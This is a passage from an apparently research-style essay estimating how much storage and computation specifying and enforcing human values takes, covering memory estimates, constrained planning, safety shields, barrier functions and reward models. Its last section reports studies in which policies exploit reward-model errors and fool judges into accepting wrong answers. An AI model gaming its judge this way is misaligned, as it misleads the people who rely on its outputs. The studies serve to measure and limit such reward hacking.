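The size also depends on how accurate the description has to be. Arbital suggests that values may be fragile, so that an agent with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte description might achieve none of what people want. For example, it might fill the universe with everything that makes a good life except a conscious being to experience it. Dearnaley replies that most of a large description would cover unusual cases, as most of a medical textbook does. A doctor who has memorised 99.99% of the textbook is usually safe, but not if the missing part leaves them believing that large doses of strychnine cure colds.

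These positions are compatible if only a few facts are essential. An agent could then shorten the rest and keep several copies of the essential facts, which would take little extra space. Working out which facts are essential would be harder, and would require testing rather than more storage.

### What people remember in a lifetime

People learn most of their values, so the capacity of human memory might give another limit. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated this capacity in 1986. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple-choice, which can detect even a vague memory. Landauer compared the participants' scores with those of people who hadn't seen the material, converted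 the difference into bits and divided by study time.

The results were close to two bits per second for every kind of material. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* lists Landauer's totals for a 70-year life, which range from 1.8 billion bits based on reading to 3.4 billion based on pictures. The total is about 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes, after allowing for forgetting. This total would have to include every fact, face and song a person remembers as well as what they have learned about right and wrong.

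The same essay cites an estimate, based on the brain's connections, that a detailed model of one brain would take 8,000 terabytes to store, more than 40 million times Landauer's figure. Landauer's estimate is better evidence of what people retain, but it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. He emphasised this kind of limitation in the title of a later reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Noticing that a friend is upset may be more like riding a bicycle than remembering a sentence, so 175 megabytes is a reasonable upper limit for the moral facts and examples someone can recall, but not for their moral judgement.

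For comparison, the essay cites an estimate that everything an adult knows about their language takes up 1.5 megabytes. Nearly all of this is the meanings of words, including "cruel," "promise" and "fair."

### Counting values in conversations and choices

*Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and identified 3,307 values in Claude's responses and 2,483 in what users wrote. It defined a value as any normative consideration that appeared to influence a response to a subjective question, so the list includes "factual accuracy" as well as "human wellbeing."

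A list of 3,307 labels with 20 characters each would take up about 66 kilobytes. But the labels only name the values, and their number depends on how finely researchers divide the subject. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) grouped labels with similar meanings, which reduced the list to 339. It then checked which of these appeared in each of 309,815 conversations and looked for values that tended to occur together. The four most important patterns, such as warmth versus rigour, accounted for only 15% of the variation.

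This is only weak evidence against the idea that a few underlying quantities explain most values, because some of the remaining variation could come from labelling mistakes. The 15% also describes only the variation left after the researchers adjusted for the topic, the task and the user's own values. The way Claude answers questions may have a different structure from what people care about.

Another approach tests how well a short list of principles predicts people's choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, started with pairs of chatbot answers and a record of which one people preferred. A language model proposed principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output." The researchers removed near-duplicates, tested how often each principle agreed with the recorded choices, and kept the best ones. A language model then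 used the list to predict choices it hadn't seen.

The model predicted ordinary preferences about as well without the list as with it. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one. The model agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with one. The list therefore contained useful information, but using it still depended on the model's own interpretation of words such as "polite."

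Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested lists of 30 principles on three sets of preferences. For new choices between two answers, the lists predicted the preferred answer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If both answers are equally likely to be chosen, each choice contains one bit of information, and predictions that are right 65% of the time supply only about 0.07 bits per choice. Some of the rest may be inconsistency in people's choices, which no list could predict.

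The same 30 principles didn't always lead to the same choice. Having a language model apply the whole list and counting one vote per principle gave the same answer only 73% of the time. Rewriting the principles more clearly raised this to 78%. Different models also disagreed about which answer a principle supported. Thirty principles of 100 characters each would take up just 3 kilobytes, but that doesn't include whatever an agent needs to interpret them and settle conflicts between them.

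The evidence on how many principles are enough is mixed. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) found that new principles soon began to repeat earlier ones, and that 1.5% of the data was enough to find a core set. But in *PReMISE* (2026), a set of 20 criteria had an effective dimensionality of 15 on one dataset, so most of the criteria still captured something different. Both papers studied the quality of chatbot answers, which is a much narrower subject than how to live well.

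### The share of an agent's storage

At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte (10¹² bytes). The table compares the main estimates with a model of that size and with one of Shulman's exabyte probes.

| Estimate | Size | Share of a terabyte | Share of an exabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's outline of the hypothalamus, at 5,000 lines | 250 kilobytes | 0.000025% | one part in 4 trillion |
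| Dearnaley's lower figure | 100 megabytes | 0.01% | one part in 10 billion |
| Landauer's lifetime memory | 175 megabytes | about 0.02% | one part in 6 billion |
| One copy of the genome | 775 megabytes | about 0.08% | one part in 1.3 billion |
| Dearnaley's upper figure | 1 terabyte | 100% | one part in a million |

The premise that the specification is small holds in every row for the exabyte probe. Shulman's gigabyte falls inside Dearnaley's range, and even a terabyte would take up only a millionth of the probe's storage. The premise is much less secure for the terabyte model because Dearnaley's upper figure would fill it, although much of that terabyte is knowledge a capable agent would need anyway.

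These figures are all for one description of human values in general. An agent that had to respect each person's particular wishes would need more. *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* suggests that a kilobyte could hold enough test scores and background facts to predict a lot about someone. A kilobyte for each of 8 billion people comes to 8 terabytes, eight times Dearnaley's upper figure. Storing everything each person remembers would take 175 megabytes per person, or 1.4 exabytes in total, which is more than the probe can hold. An agent could avoid storing most of this by asking people what they want, but a probe billions of light years away could not.

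We also can't estimate the exponent *a* from the table, because it compares fixed descriptions with agents of different sizes. If Dearnaley is right that a final model of human values would be vast, the specification might grow along with the agent. But to stay at 0.01% of the agent's size as the agent grew from a terabyte to an exabyte, the specification would have to grow from 100 megabytes to 100 terabytes, or about 20 million of Dearnaley's thousand-page books.

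## What it costs to enforce constraints in planning and reinforcement learning

We can't tell from the size of a specification how much computation an agent needs to obey it. Engineers have measured run times for enforcing simple rules, such as keeping a car on a track or a motor's current below a limit. These rules are much narrower than human values, but the measurements help show whether enforcing a constraint takes a smaller share of an agent's computation as it does more planning.

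### Limits on average cost

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It has states, actions, a reward *r*(*i*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *i*, and a probability *P*(*j* | *i*, *a*) that this action leads to state *j*. A discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs *c*(*i*, *a*), and the agent must keep the expected total of each below a limit *d*. The delivery robot's reward could be the minutes it saves, with a cost of 1 each time it crosses the playground.

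A planner can solve either kind of problem as a linear program, in which it maximises a sum subject to conditions that are also sums. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the constrained version. Its variables are frequencies, where *x*(*i*, *a*) is the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *i*, with later times discounted. The planner chooses frequencies of zero or more to maximise

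Σ *r*(*i*, *a*) × *x*(*i*, *a*)

subject to a balance equation for every state *j*,

visits to *j* = *α*(*j*) + *γ* × Σ *P*(*j* | *i*, *a*) × *x*(*i*, *a*)

and a limit for every cost,

Σ *c*(*i*, *a*) × *x*(*i*, *a*) ≤ *d*.

Each Σ sums over all states *i* and actions *a*, and the number of visits to *j* is the sum of *x*(*j*, *a*) over all actions. *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) explains that, in the version without discounting, the balance equation makes the number of visits to state *j* equal the probability of starting there, *α*(*j*), plus the expected number of arrivals. The planner gets a policy by dividing *x*(*i*, *a*) by the number of visits to *i*, which gives the probability of choosing action *a* there.

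With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program has 10,000 variables and 1,000 balance equations. Five limits add five rows, or 0.5%. With a million states, the same five limits would still add five rows, or 0.0005%, so by this measure *a* is 0.

Counting rows can understate how much constraints add to the problem. If each action can lead to four other states, each of the 10,000 variables appears in five balance equations, which makes 50,000 coefficients. A limit on something every action uses, such as energy, adds 10,000 more. Five such limits double the total on a map of any size, so *a* is 1. A limit on crossing the playground involves only the few actions that cross it. If the number of these actions stays the same as the map grows, *a* is close to 0 again.

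### Where constraints stop being cheap

If the limit allows the robot to cross the playground on 30% of its deliveries, the best policy may be to cross at random with a probability of 30%. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) argues against such randomness because people want predictable machines, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A deterministic policy avoids this by always choosing the same action in the same state.

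When there are no constraints, at least one of the best policies is always deterministic. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that adding constraints makes finding the best deterministic policy NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution method. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) notes that linear programming doesn't apply to this problem, and that the usual method of turning limits into penalties fails too.

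The difficulty resembles packing a bag with a weight limit. Suppose the robot has 40 deliveries, each with a risky shortcut, and a limit on its total risk. If it can randomise, it ranks the shortcuts by minutes saved per unit of risk and takes them in order until it reaches the limit, randomising only whether to take the last one. If it has to decide yes or no for each shortcut, the best set may not follow that order, and there are about a trillion possible sets. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022) uses this packing problem to prove a related hardness result.

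An agent can avoid most of this difficulty by accepting a slightly worse plan. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* proves that a planner can find nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time. The result also covers limits that must hold at every moment instead of on average. A car that meets its fuel limit on average may still run out on some trips, so to meet the limit at every moment it must track how much fuel it has used.

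Rules about sequences of events, which engineers write in temporal logic, also require memory. To obey "after a child waves, stay below walking pace until the next street," the robot must remember whether a child has waved. Tracking this doubles the number of states, and ten independent rules of this kind multiply it by 1,024. If the rules stay the same while the map grows, planning takes about 1,024 times as long on every map, so *a* is 1.

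A single requirement to reach a target can make planning hard. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) considers an agent that must have the best possible chance of reaching a target. It proves that finding the lowest-cost deterministic policy that meets this requirement is as hard as finding a route that visits every point on a map exactly once.

The limits in the linear program also hold only on average over the agent's possible starting states. If the robot starts at its depot on 99 days out of 100 and outside a school on the remaining day, a plan could meet the limit on average and still be dangerous when the robot starts outside the school. Requiring each of the five limits to hold from each of the 1,000 states creates 5,000 conditions, and this number grows in proportion to the number of states.

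### Penalties during training

Most robots have far too many states for a linear program, so engineers train a policy by reinforcement learning instead. Lagrangian methods turn each limit into a penalty with an adjustable price, *λ*. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they work with PPO, a widely used training algorithm:

1. The policy acts for a while, and the training system records its rewards and costs.
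2. The system estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, once for reward and once for cost. It usually trains a separate network, called a critic, for each estimate.
3. Training makes an action more likely if its reward was better than expected, and less likely if its cost was higher, with *λ* setting the weight of the cost.
4. If the average cost is above the limit, *λ* rises. If it is below, *λ* falls.

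Adjusting *λ*, the weight on the penalty, takes hardly any computation. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card to train a simulated four-legged robot under a speed limit. Ordinary PPO with a Lagrangian penalty took about 3.23 hours, and a more elaborate way of adjusting *λ* took 3.28 hours, or 1.5% more. Training critics takes more computation. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compared how long several methods took to update their networks, and found that training critics took a lot of time in every method that used them.

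If the policy and both critics are the same size, the cost critic accounts for a third of the training computation, excluding the simulator. With five constraints and a critic for each, the cost critics would account for five sevenths. A more capable agent may need larger critics as well as a larger policy, in which case the share stays the same and *a* is 1 during training. The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much. On a single Nvidia T4 card, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found that a Lagrangian method that reuses old experience took roughly twice as long as methods that learn only from new experience.

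Training builds the limits into the policy network. Afterwards the robot needs only that policy, so it uses no more computation per decision than a robot without constraints. But the policy isn't guaranteed to stay within the limits on any particular trip. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, counts a policy as safe if its total cost stays below 25 per episode. In one of *SB-TRPO*'s tasks, the policy trained with a Lagrangian penalty was reckless around hazards.

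### Shields computed in advance

A shield blocks unsafe actions before the agent takes them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the method in small grid worlds, one of which has a slippery cliff and lava. Before training starts, a program works out, for each action in each state, how likely the agent is to ever touch the lava if it acts as safely as possible afterward. It marks an action as unsafe if this probability is above a threshold. After that, the agent only has to look up which actions the shield allows.

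Looking up an action is quick, but building the table requires a calculation for every state. The table doubles in size with every yes-or-no fact the agent has to track. The test problems in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) range from 81 states to about 100,000 for a version of Pac-Man. The program may also have to repeat the calculations. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent learns how its world works during training, and by default the system recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

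A mathematical proof can replace the table. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point *e*. The train is at position *x* with speed *v*, and once every *T* seconds it can either accelerate at rate *A* or brake at rate *B*. The shield allows it to accelerate only if

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

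The left side is the distance the train would travel if it accelerated until the next decision and then braked to a stop. At 30 metres per second, with *A* and *B* both at 4 metres per second squared and a decision every second, that distance is 176.5 metres. The train may therefore accelerate with 200 metres left but must brake with 170. A dozen arithmetic operations at each decision keep the train safe indefinitely because someone has already proved that the rule works at every speed and position.

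Feng and colleagues tested shields like this on agents that had to estimate unknown facts, such as the slope of the track, from noisy measurements. The shields became less restrictive as these estimates improved.

| Task | Average crashes in training without a shield | With a shield | Final score without a shield | With a shield | Shield's share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one unknown slope | 111 | 0 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 14.3% |
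| Train on varying slopes | 94 to 103 | 0 | 9.5 to 10.0 | 9.1 | 2.5% |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.8% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 7.2% |

Estimating the unknown facts took up most of the shields' computation. On the single slope, estimation took 2.38 of the shield's 2.44 milliseconds per step. Without estimation, the shields took between 0.05 and 0.23 milliseconds per step, or about 0.4% to 1.6% of training time. A larger policy network would take longer to train and run, but the shield's formula would stay the same, so *a* would be close to 0.

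People did much of the work in advance. They had to write a model of each task and prove 32 statements about the models. Software proved 27 of these with little or no help, and Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user could prove the others in under an hour. The guarantee also depends on the model being accurate. If the train's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the formula could let it accelerate when it shouldn't.

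### A small optimisation at every step

Control barrier functions suit machines that move continuously. An engineer chooses a function *h* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The machine may use a control only if *h* falls no faster than *α* times *h*, where *α* is a chosen rate. Suppose *h* is a robot's distance from a wall and *α* is 2 per second. The robot can approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is one metre away, and at up to 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. If its planner outputs a speed of 3 metres per second at one metre, a filter that enforces this rule reduces the speed to 2.

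With several controls and several limits, the filter has to find the permitted control closest to the one the planner asked for. It minimises

‖*u* − *u*ₚₗₐₙ‖²

subject to one condition of the form "rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*" for each limit. Here *u* is a list of controls, such as steering and acceleration. Engineers call this a quadratic program, and for many machines they can solve it very quickly.

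Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, ran a safety filter on an electric motor that needs a new command every 150 microseconds. They solved the optimisation in advance for every situation, which divided the situations into 127 regions with a simple formula for each. On a dSPACE1007 controller, finding the region and applying its formula took at most 28.04 microseconds, or 19% of the available time. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the filter took an average of 3.4 milliseconds out of every 100.

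*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) defines a region by which limits are restricting the machine at that moment. The number of regions can grow quickly as engineers add limits, since 10 limits have 1,024 possible combinations and 20 have more than a million. But normally no more limits can restrict the machine at once than it has controls, so an aircraft with two controls and 20 limits has only 211 combinations to consider. The same limits also tend to restrict the machine for many steps in a row. In a simulated aircraft, the safety filter had to work out which limits those were at only 8 of 3,000 steps, and used a known formula at the rest.

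The optimisation is smaller still if there is only one safety limit. For a machine with *n* controls, each with a maximum and minimum, *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives a method that considers at most 2*n* points at which a control reaches its maximum or minimum. Giving a car a better planner doesn't add controls, so *a* is close to 0 for this part of the work.

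Even a short calculation can matter in a fast machine. In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a control can become unsafe while the filter is still computing it. They start each calculation early enough to allow for the delay. In a simulated spacecraft approach, this was safe and needed fewer optimisations than a filter that ran at regular intervals. Training may involve thousands of simulated robots at once, and Mestres and colleagues consider it prohibitive to solve an optimisation for every action of every robot.

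All of these filters depend on a good function *h*, and finding one can be much harder than using it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares several on a simulated car that had to race around a track without leaving it. The car had five state variables. Three hand-built functions kept it safe in 68%, 73% and 86% of 100 trials, and one computed by reachability analysis kept it safe in all of them.

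Engineers can also build timing rules into *h*. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) turns a temporal-logic rule into a fixed function in advance, so the filter doesn't need to track time.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works out which states are safe by considering everything that could happen from each one. A program covers the possible states with a grid and records how far each point is from failure. It then works backwards through time to calculate how close to failure the machine would come from each point, assuming the best possible control and, in many versions, the worst possible disturbance. Points from which the machine never reaches failure are safe, and the calculated values can serve as the function *h*.

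The work grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because a grid with *M* points for each of *n* variables has *Mⁿ* points in total. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives a fuller formula for machines that switch between modes, such as the gaits of a walking robot. Computation grows linearly with how far ahead the program looks, quadratically with the number of modes, and exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Wang and colleagues needed a grid of about 159 million points for a car with five state variables, and they consider six variables the practical limit on standard hardware.

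Faster hardware and software have made small problems much easier. Engineers used to spend minutes or hours on each calculation before the robot started moving. Weekly and Bayen (2026, *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*) used one Nvidia RTX 4000 Ada card to repeat the whole calculation while a robot would be moving.

| State variables | Points per variable | Total points | Time |
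|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 8.9 milliseconds |
| 3 | 101 | 1.03 million | 102 milliseconds |
| 4 | 31 | 924,000 | 16 milliseconds |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 milliseconds |

Weekly and Bayen note that the growth is still exponential in the number of variables. If time rose only in proportion to the total number of points, six variables with 51 points each would take almost ten minutes, and ten variables would take over 120 years. At four bytes per point, the ten-variable table would fill nearly half the storage of one of Shulman's exabyte probes.

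An agent that planned with the same kind of table would have the same problem, so reachability would take a constant share of its computation and *a* would be 1. But a capable agent is more likely to plan with a trained network, whose size need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. An exact guarantee would then soon take more computation than everything else the agent did, and *a* would be well above 1. The exact checks of moral principles discussed earlier have the same problem.

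Engineers can avoid the grid by training a network to estimate how safe each state is. For the five-variable car, one such method took Wang and colleagues 6 to 12 hours on ordinary processors, or less than an hour on a graphics card. They also trained networks for a more realistic race car with seven variables. Filters based on these networks kept the car safe in 98.8% to 100% of trials.

A trained network can be wrong, so engineers have to test it. Suppose they try *N* random starting states and the car is safe every time. They can then conclude that at most a fraction *ε* of such states are unsafe, with a probability of at most *β* that the sample misled them, if

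(1 − *ε*)ᴺ ≤ *β*.

For *ε* at 1% and *β* at one in ten billion, about 2,300 tests are enough. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, but a stricter guarantee needs more tests, about 23 million if *ε* is one in a million. Wang and colleagues ran a million tests of two seconds each and could certify between 21% and 51% of the states the car might drive in, depending on the method. A guarantee based on tests is much weaker than a proof, because it permits rare failures and applies only to states like those in the sample.

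### When constraints save computation

A rule that forbids an action outright can make planning easier, because the planner can drop that action. If rules forbid three of the ten actions in every state, the linear program has 7,000 variables instead of 10,000. The saving is greater in a search through sequences of actions. Cutting the options from ten to seven at each of ten steps reduces the number of sequences by more than 97%, from ten billion to about 282 million. The delivery robot in the earlier example used 1% as much computation to check a route as to predict its results, so a check that removed this many options would save far more computation than it used.

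Rules can also shorten training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* found that an agent with a shield could concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error how to avoid an adversary. However, this only helps if the agent can recognise a forbidden option before exploring it. A limit on total cost, for example, excludes nothing until the agent has used most of its budget.

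These savings don't give a constrained agent an advantage over the best possible unconstrained rival, which could ignore the same options when that helped and use them when they were worth more. The constrained agent may achieve less, as in Feng and colleagues' first train task, where the score fell from 8.3 to 7.0.

| Method | What takes computation | When | As the state grows | As constraints increase |
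|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program with average limits | Extra rows | During planning | Share of rows shrinks, but share of coefficients may stay constant | One row each |
| Lagrangian penalty | Cost critic | During training | Grows with the critic, often alongside the policy | Up to one critic each |
| Shield from a table | Checking every state and action, then a lookup | In advance, and again if the model changes | Exponential in the number of state variables | Little for another forbidden state, but rules that need memory multiply the states |
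| Shield from a proof | Human work, then a short formula | Proof in advance, formula at every action | Formula may stay short, but the proof may get harder | At least one more condition to prove and check |
| Control barrier function | Finding *h*, then a small optimisation | *h* in advance, optimisation at every action | Optimisation depends mainly on the number of controls, but *h* gets harder to find | One condition each, with more combinations if the filter lists them all |
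| Reachability on a grid | A value for every grid point | Usually in advance, or repeatedly for up to about four variables | Exponential in the number of state variables | Little, because one table can combine several limits |

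## Whether reward models must grow with the models they train

Nobody has a formula for good advice or a good story, so to train a language model on such tasks, AI developers usually build a second network, called a reward model, that scores answers roughly as people would. The reward model is a learned specification of the goal, and its size is easy to compare with the size of the policy, the model it trains. The value of *a* is 1 if the reward model has to grow in proportion to the policy, and 0 if one small reward model can train policies of any size.

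### From comparisons to a score

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the usual method. People read pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train it so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people chose:

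probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here *x* is A's score minus B's. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance.

In the next stage, the policy writes several answers to each question and the reward model scores them. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from changing too much. After training, the policy can answer without the reward model, so this is a way of compiling values.

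A simpler method, best-of-*n*, skips the second stage. Each time someone asks a question, the policy generates *n* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. The judge therefore has to run on every answer for as long as the system is in use.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a reward model much smaller than the largest policy. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and the largest policy had 175 billion, so the reward model made up about 3% of their combined size. People clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI had started from. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

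### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates what people want. For example, if people usually chose the longer answer in the training comparisons, the reward model may give a high score to a needlessly long answer. A policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit errors like this. The score will then keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

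Measuring reward model overoptimisation with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of those comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

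To measure how far a policy had moved, they used its KL divergence, which increases as its answers become less like those of the starting policy. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The coefficient *α* sets how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* sets how quickly the judge's errors undo the improvement. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-*n* peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and returns to 0 when *d* is 4. Halving *β* to 0.125 doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

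Larger reward models had a lower *β*, so a policy could train against them for longer before quality fell. But the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, so each further improvement of the same amount required multiplying the size by the same factor.

Gao and colleagues also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from training, partly because it started from a higher score, but it didn't over-optimise more. Its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between the small judge's score and the gold score was almost the same. If this held for much larger policies, developers could keep using the same judge, and *a* would be close to 0. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites the result to help justify its choice of policy.

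However, two policy sizes are very weak evidence for a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that their formulas might fail for more capable models.

Heavier optimisation may also require more information about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, small judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved, in a simplified model, that the gain in true quality can grow no faster than about

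√(the smaller of *K* and ln *M*),

where *K* is the KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons. In the experiments, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the smallest judge's results, compared with 57.1% for a straight line.

For best-of-*n*, *K* is about ln *n* − 1. If a developer wants the policy to search through ten times as many answers and still benefit from all of them, the number of comparisons therefore has to rise at least tenfold. This seems to imply an *a* of 1, but the comparisons could still be a tiny part of the total work, because people make them once and the policy does the longer search for every question.

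### Whether judging is easier than producing

Many things are easier to judge than to produce. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook, and checking a finished sudoku takes much less work than solving it. If this is true in general, a small reward model can keep improving a far more capable policy. The opposing argument is that a judge catches only the mistakes it understands, so the same diner may not notice that the soup contains poisonous mushrooms.

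In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to solve school maths problems. A judge saw each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and decided whether the solution was right. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the judges generally accepted more solutions as training went on, but average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In one accepted solution, every step was correct until the end, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

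The table shows what share of wrong answers three judges from the same family accepted.

| Judge | 0.5-billion policy: before training | After | 1.5-billion policy: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 56% | 98% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 36% | 78% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 22% | 54% |

The judge's size made a large difference and the policy's size a small one, which fits Gao and colleagues' result. Being large relative to its policy did not help a judge much. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool a judge six times its size 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool one five times its size. Size was not the only factor, since two judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters from other families ended up accepting 89% and 76% of the smaller policy's wrong answers.

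Only one of the judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a weak judge works with a much stronger policy.

Some small models' internal activity contains better judgements than the verdicts they write. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to answer science questions and scored each answer against a list of criteria. One judge was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote "yes" or "no" for each criterion. The other was a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a simple classifier trained to read the verdict from its internal activity. The classifier needed only 500 training answers labelled by a larger model, GPT-4o, and the labelling cost about $2.43.

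Training with the small judge raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge, and judging took 2.3 hours instead of 25. When Xie and colleagues applied the classifier method to larger judges, the trained policies scored lower, at 0.588 with 4 billion parameters and 0.506 with 8 billion. The larger judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but they scored the policy's attempts so similarly that the policy may have had less to learn from.

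This is good evidence that a judge can be smaller than the model it trains, at least when someone has already done a large part of the judging by writing down what a good answer to each question must contain.

### Judges that reason before they score

Developers can also spend more computation on each judgement by having the judge write out its reasoning first. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on short stories in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, and it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They used its choices to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which they then used to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion. The policy wrote two stories at a time, the judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked.

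At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately trained policies that reached a higher peak. Further training could also make a reasoning judge worse at training policies. A version that agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time.

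One of these runs clearly shows over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The gold judge had weaknesses too, since in another run 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated stage began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the story from the policy trained by an immediate judge in only 42 of 80 cases, so the advantage of those policies may depend on which model is judging.

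The results with the reasoning judge also differed from those of Gao and colleagues on the effect of policy size. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Larger policies may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

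*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) likewise found that the most accurate reward model wasn't always the best one to train with, and that the best one depended on the starting policy. So a developer with a more capable policy may need a different reward model, though not necessarily a larger one.

### Tasks with and without a cheap check

For some tasks, developers don't need a learned judge. They can check a program with unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the correct result, and a maths answer against an answer key. When Haosen Wang replaced the judge with an answer key, the larger policy's accuracy on new problems rose by 5.4 percentage points. Looking up an answer takes the same tiny amount of computation however large the policy is, so *a* is 0. Longer programs need more tests, but running them usually takes far less computation than writing the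 program with a large model.

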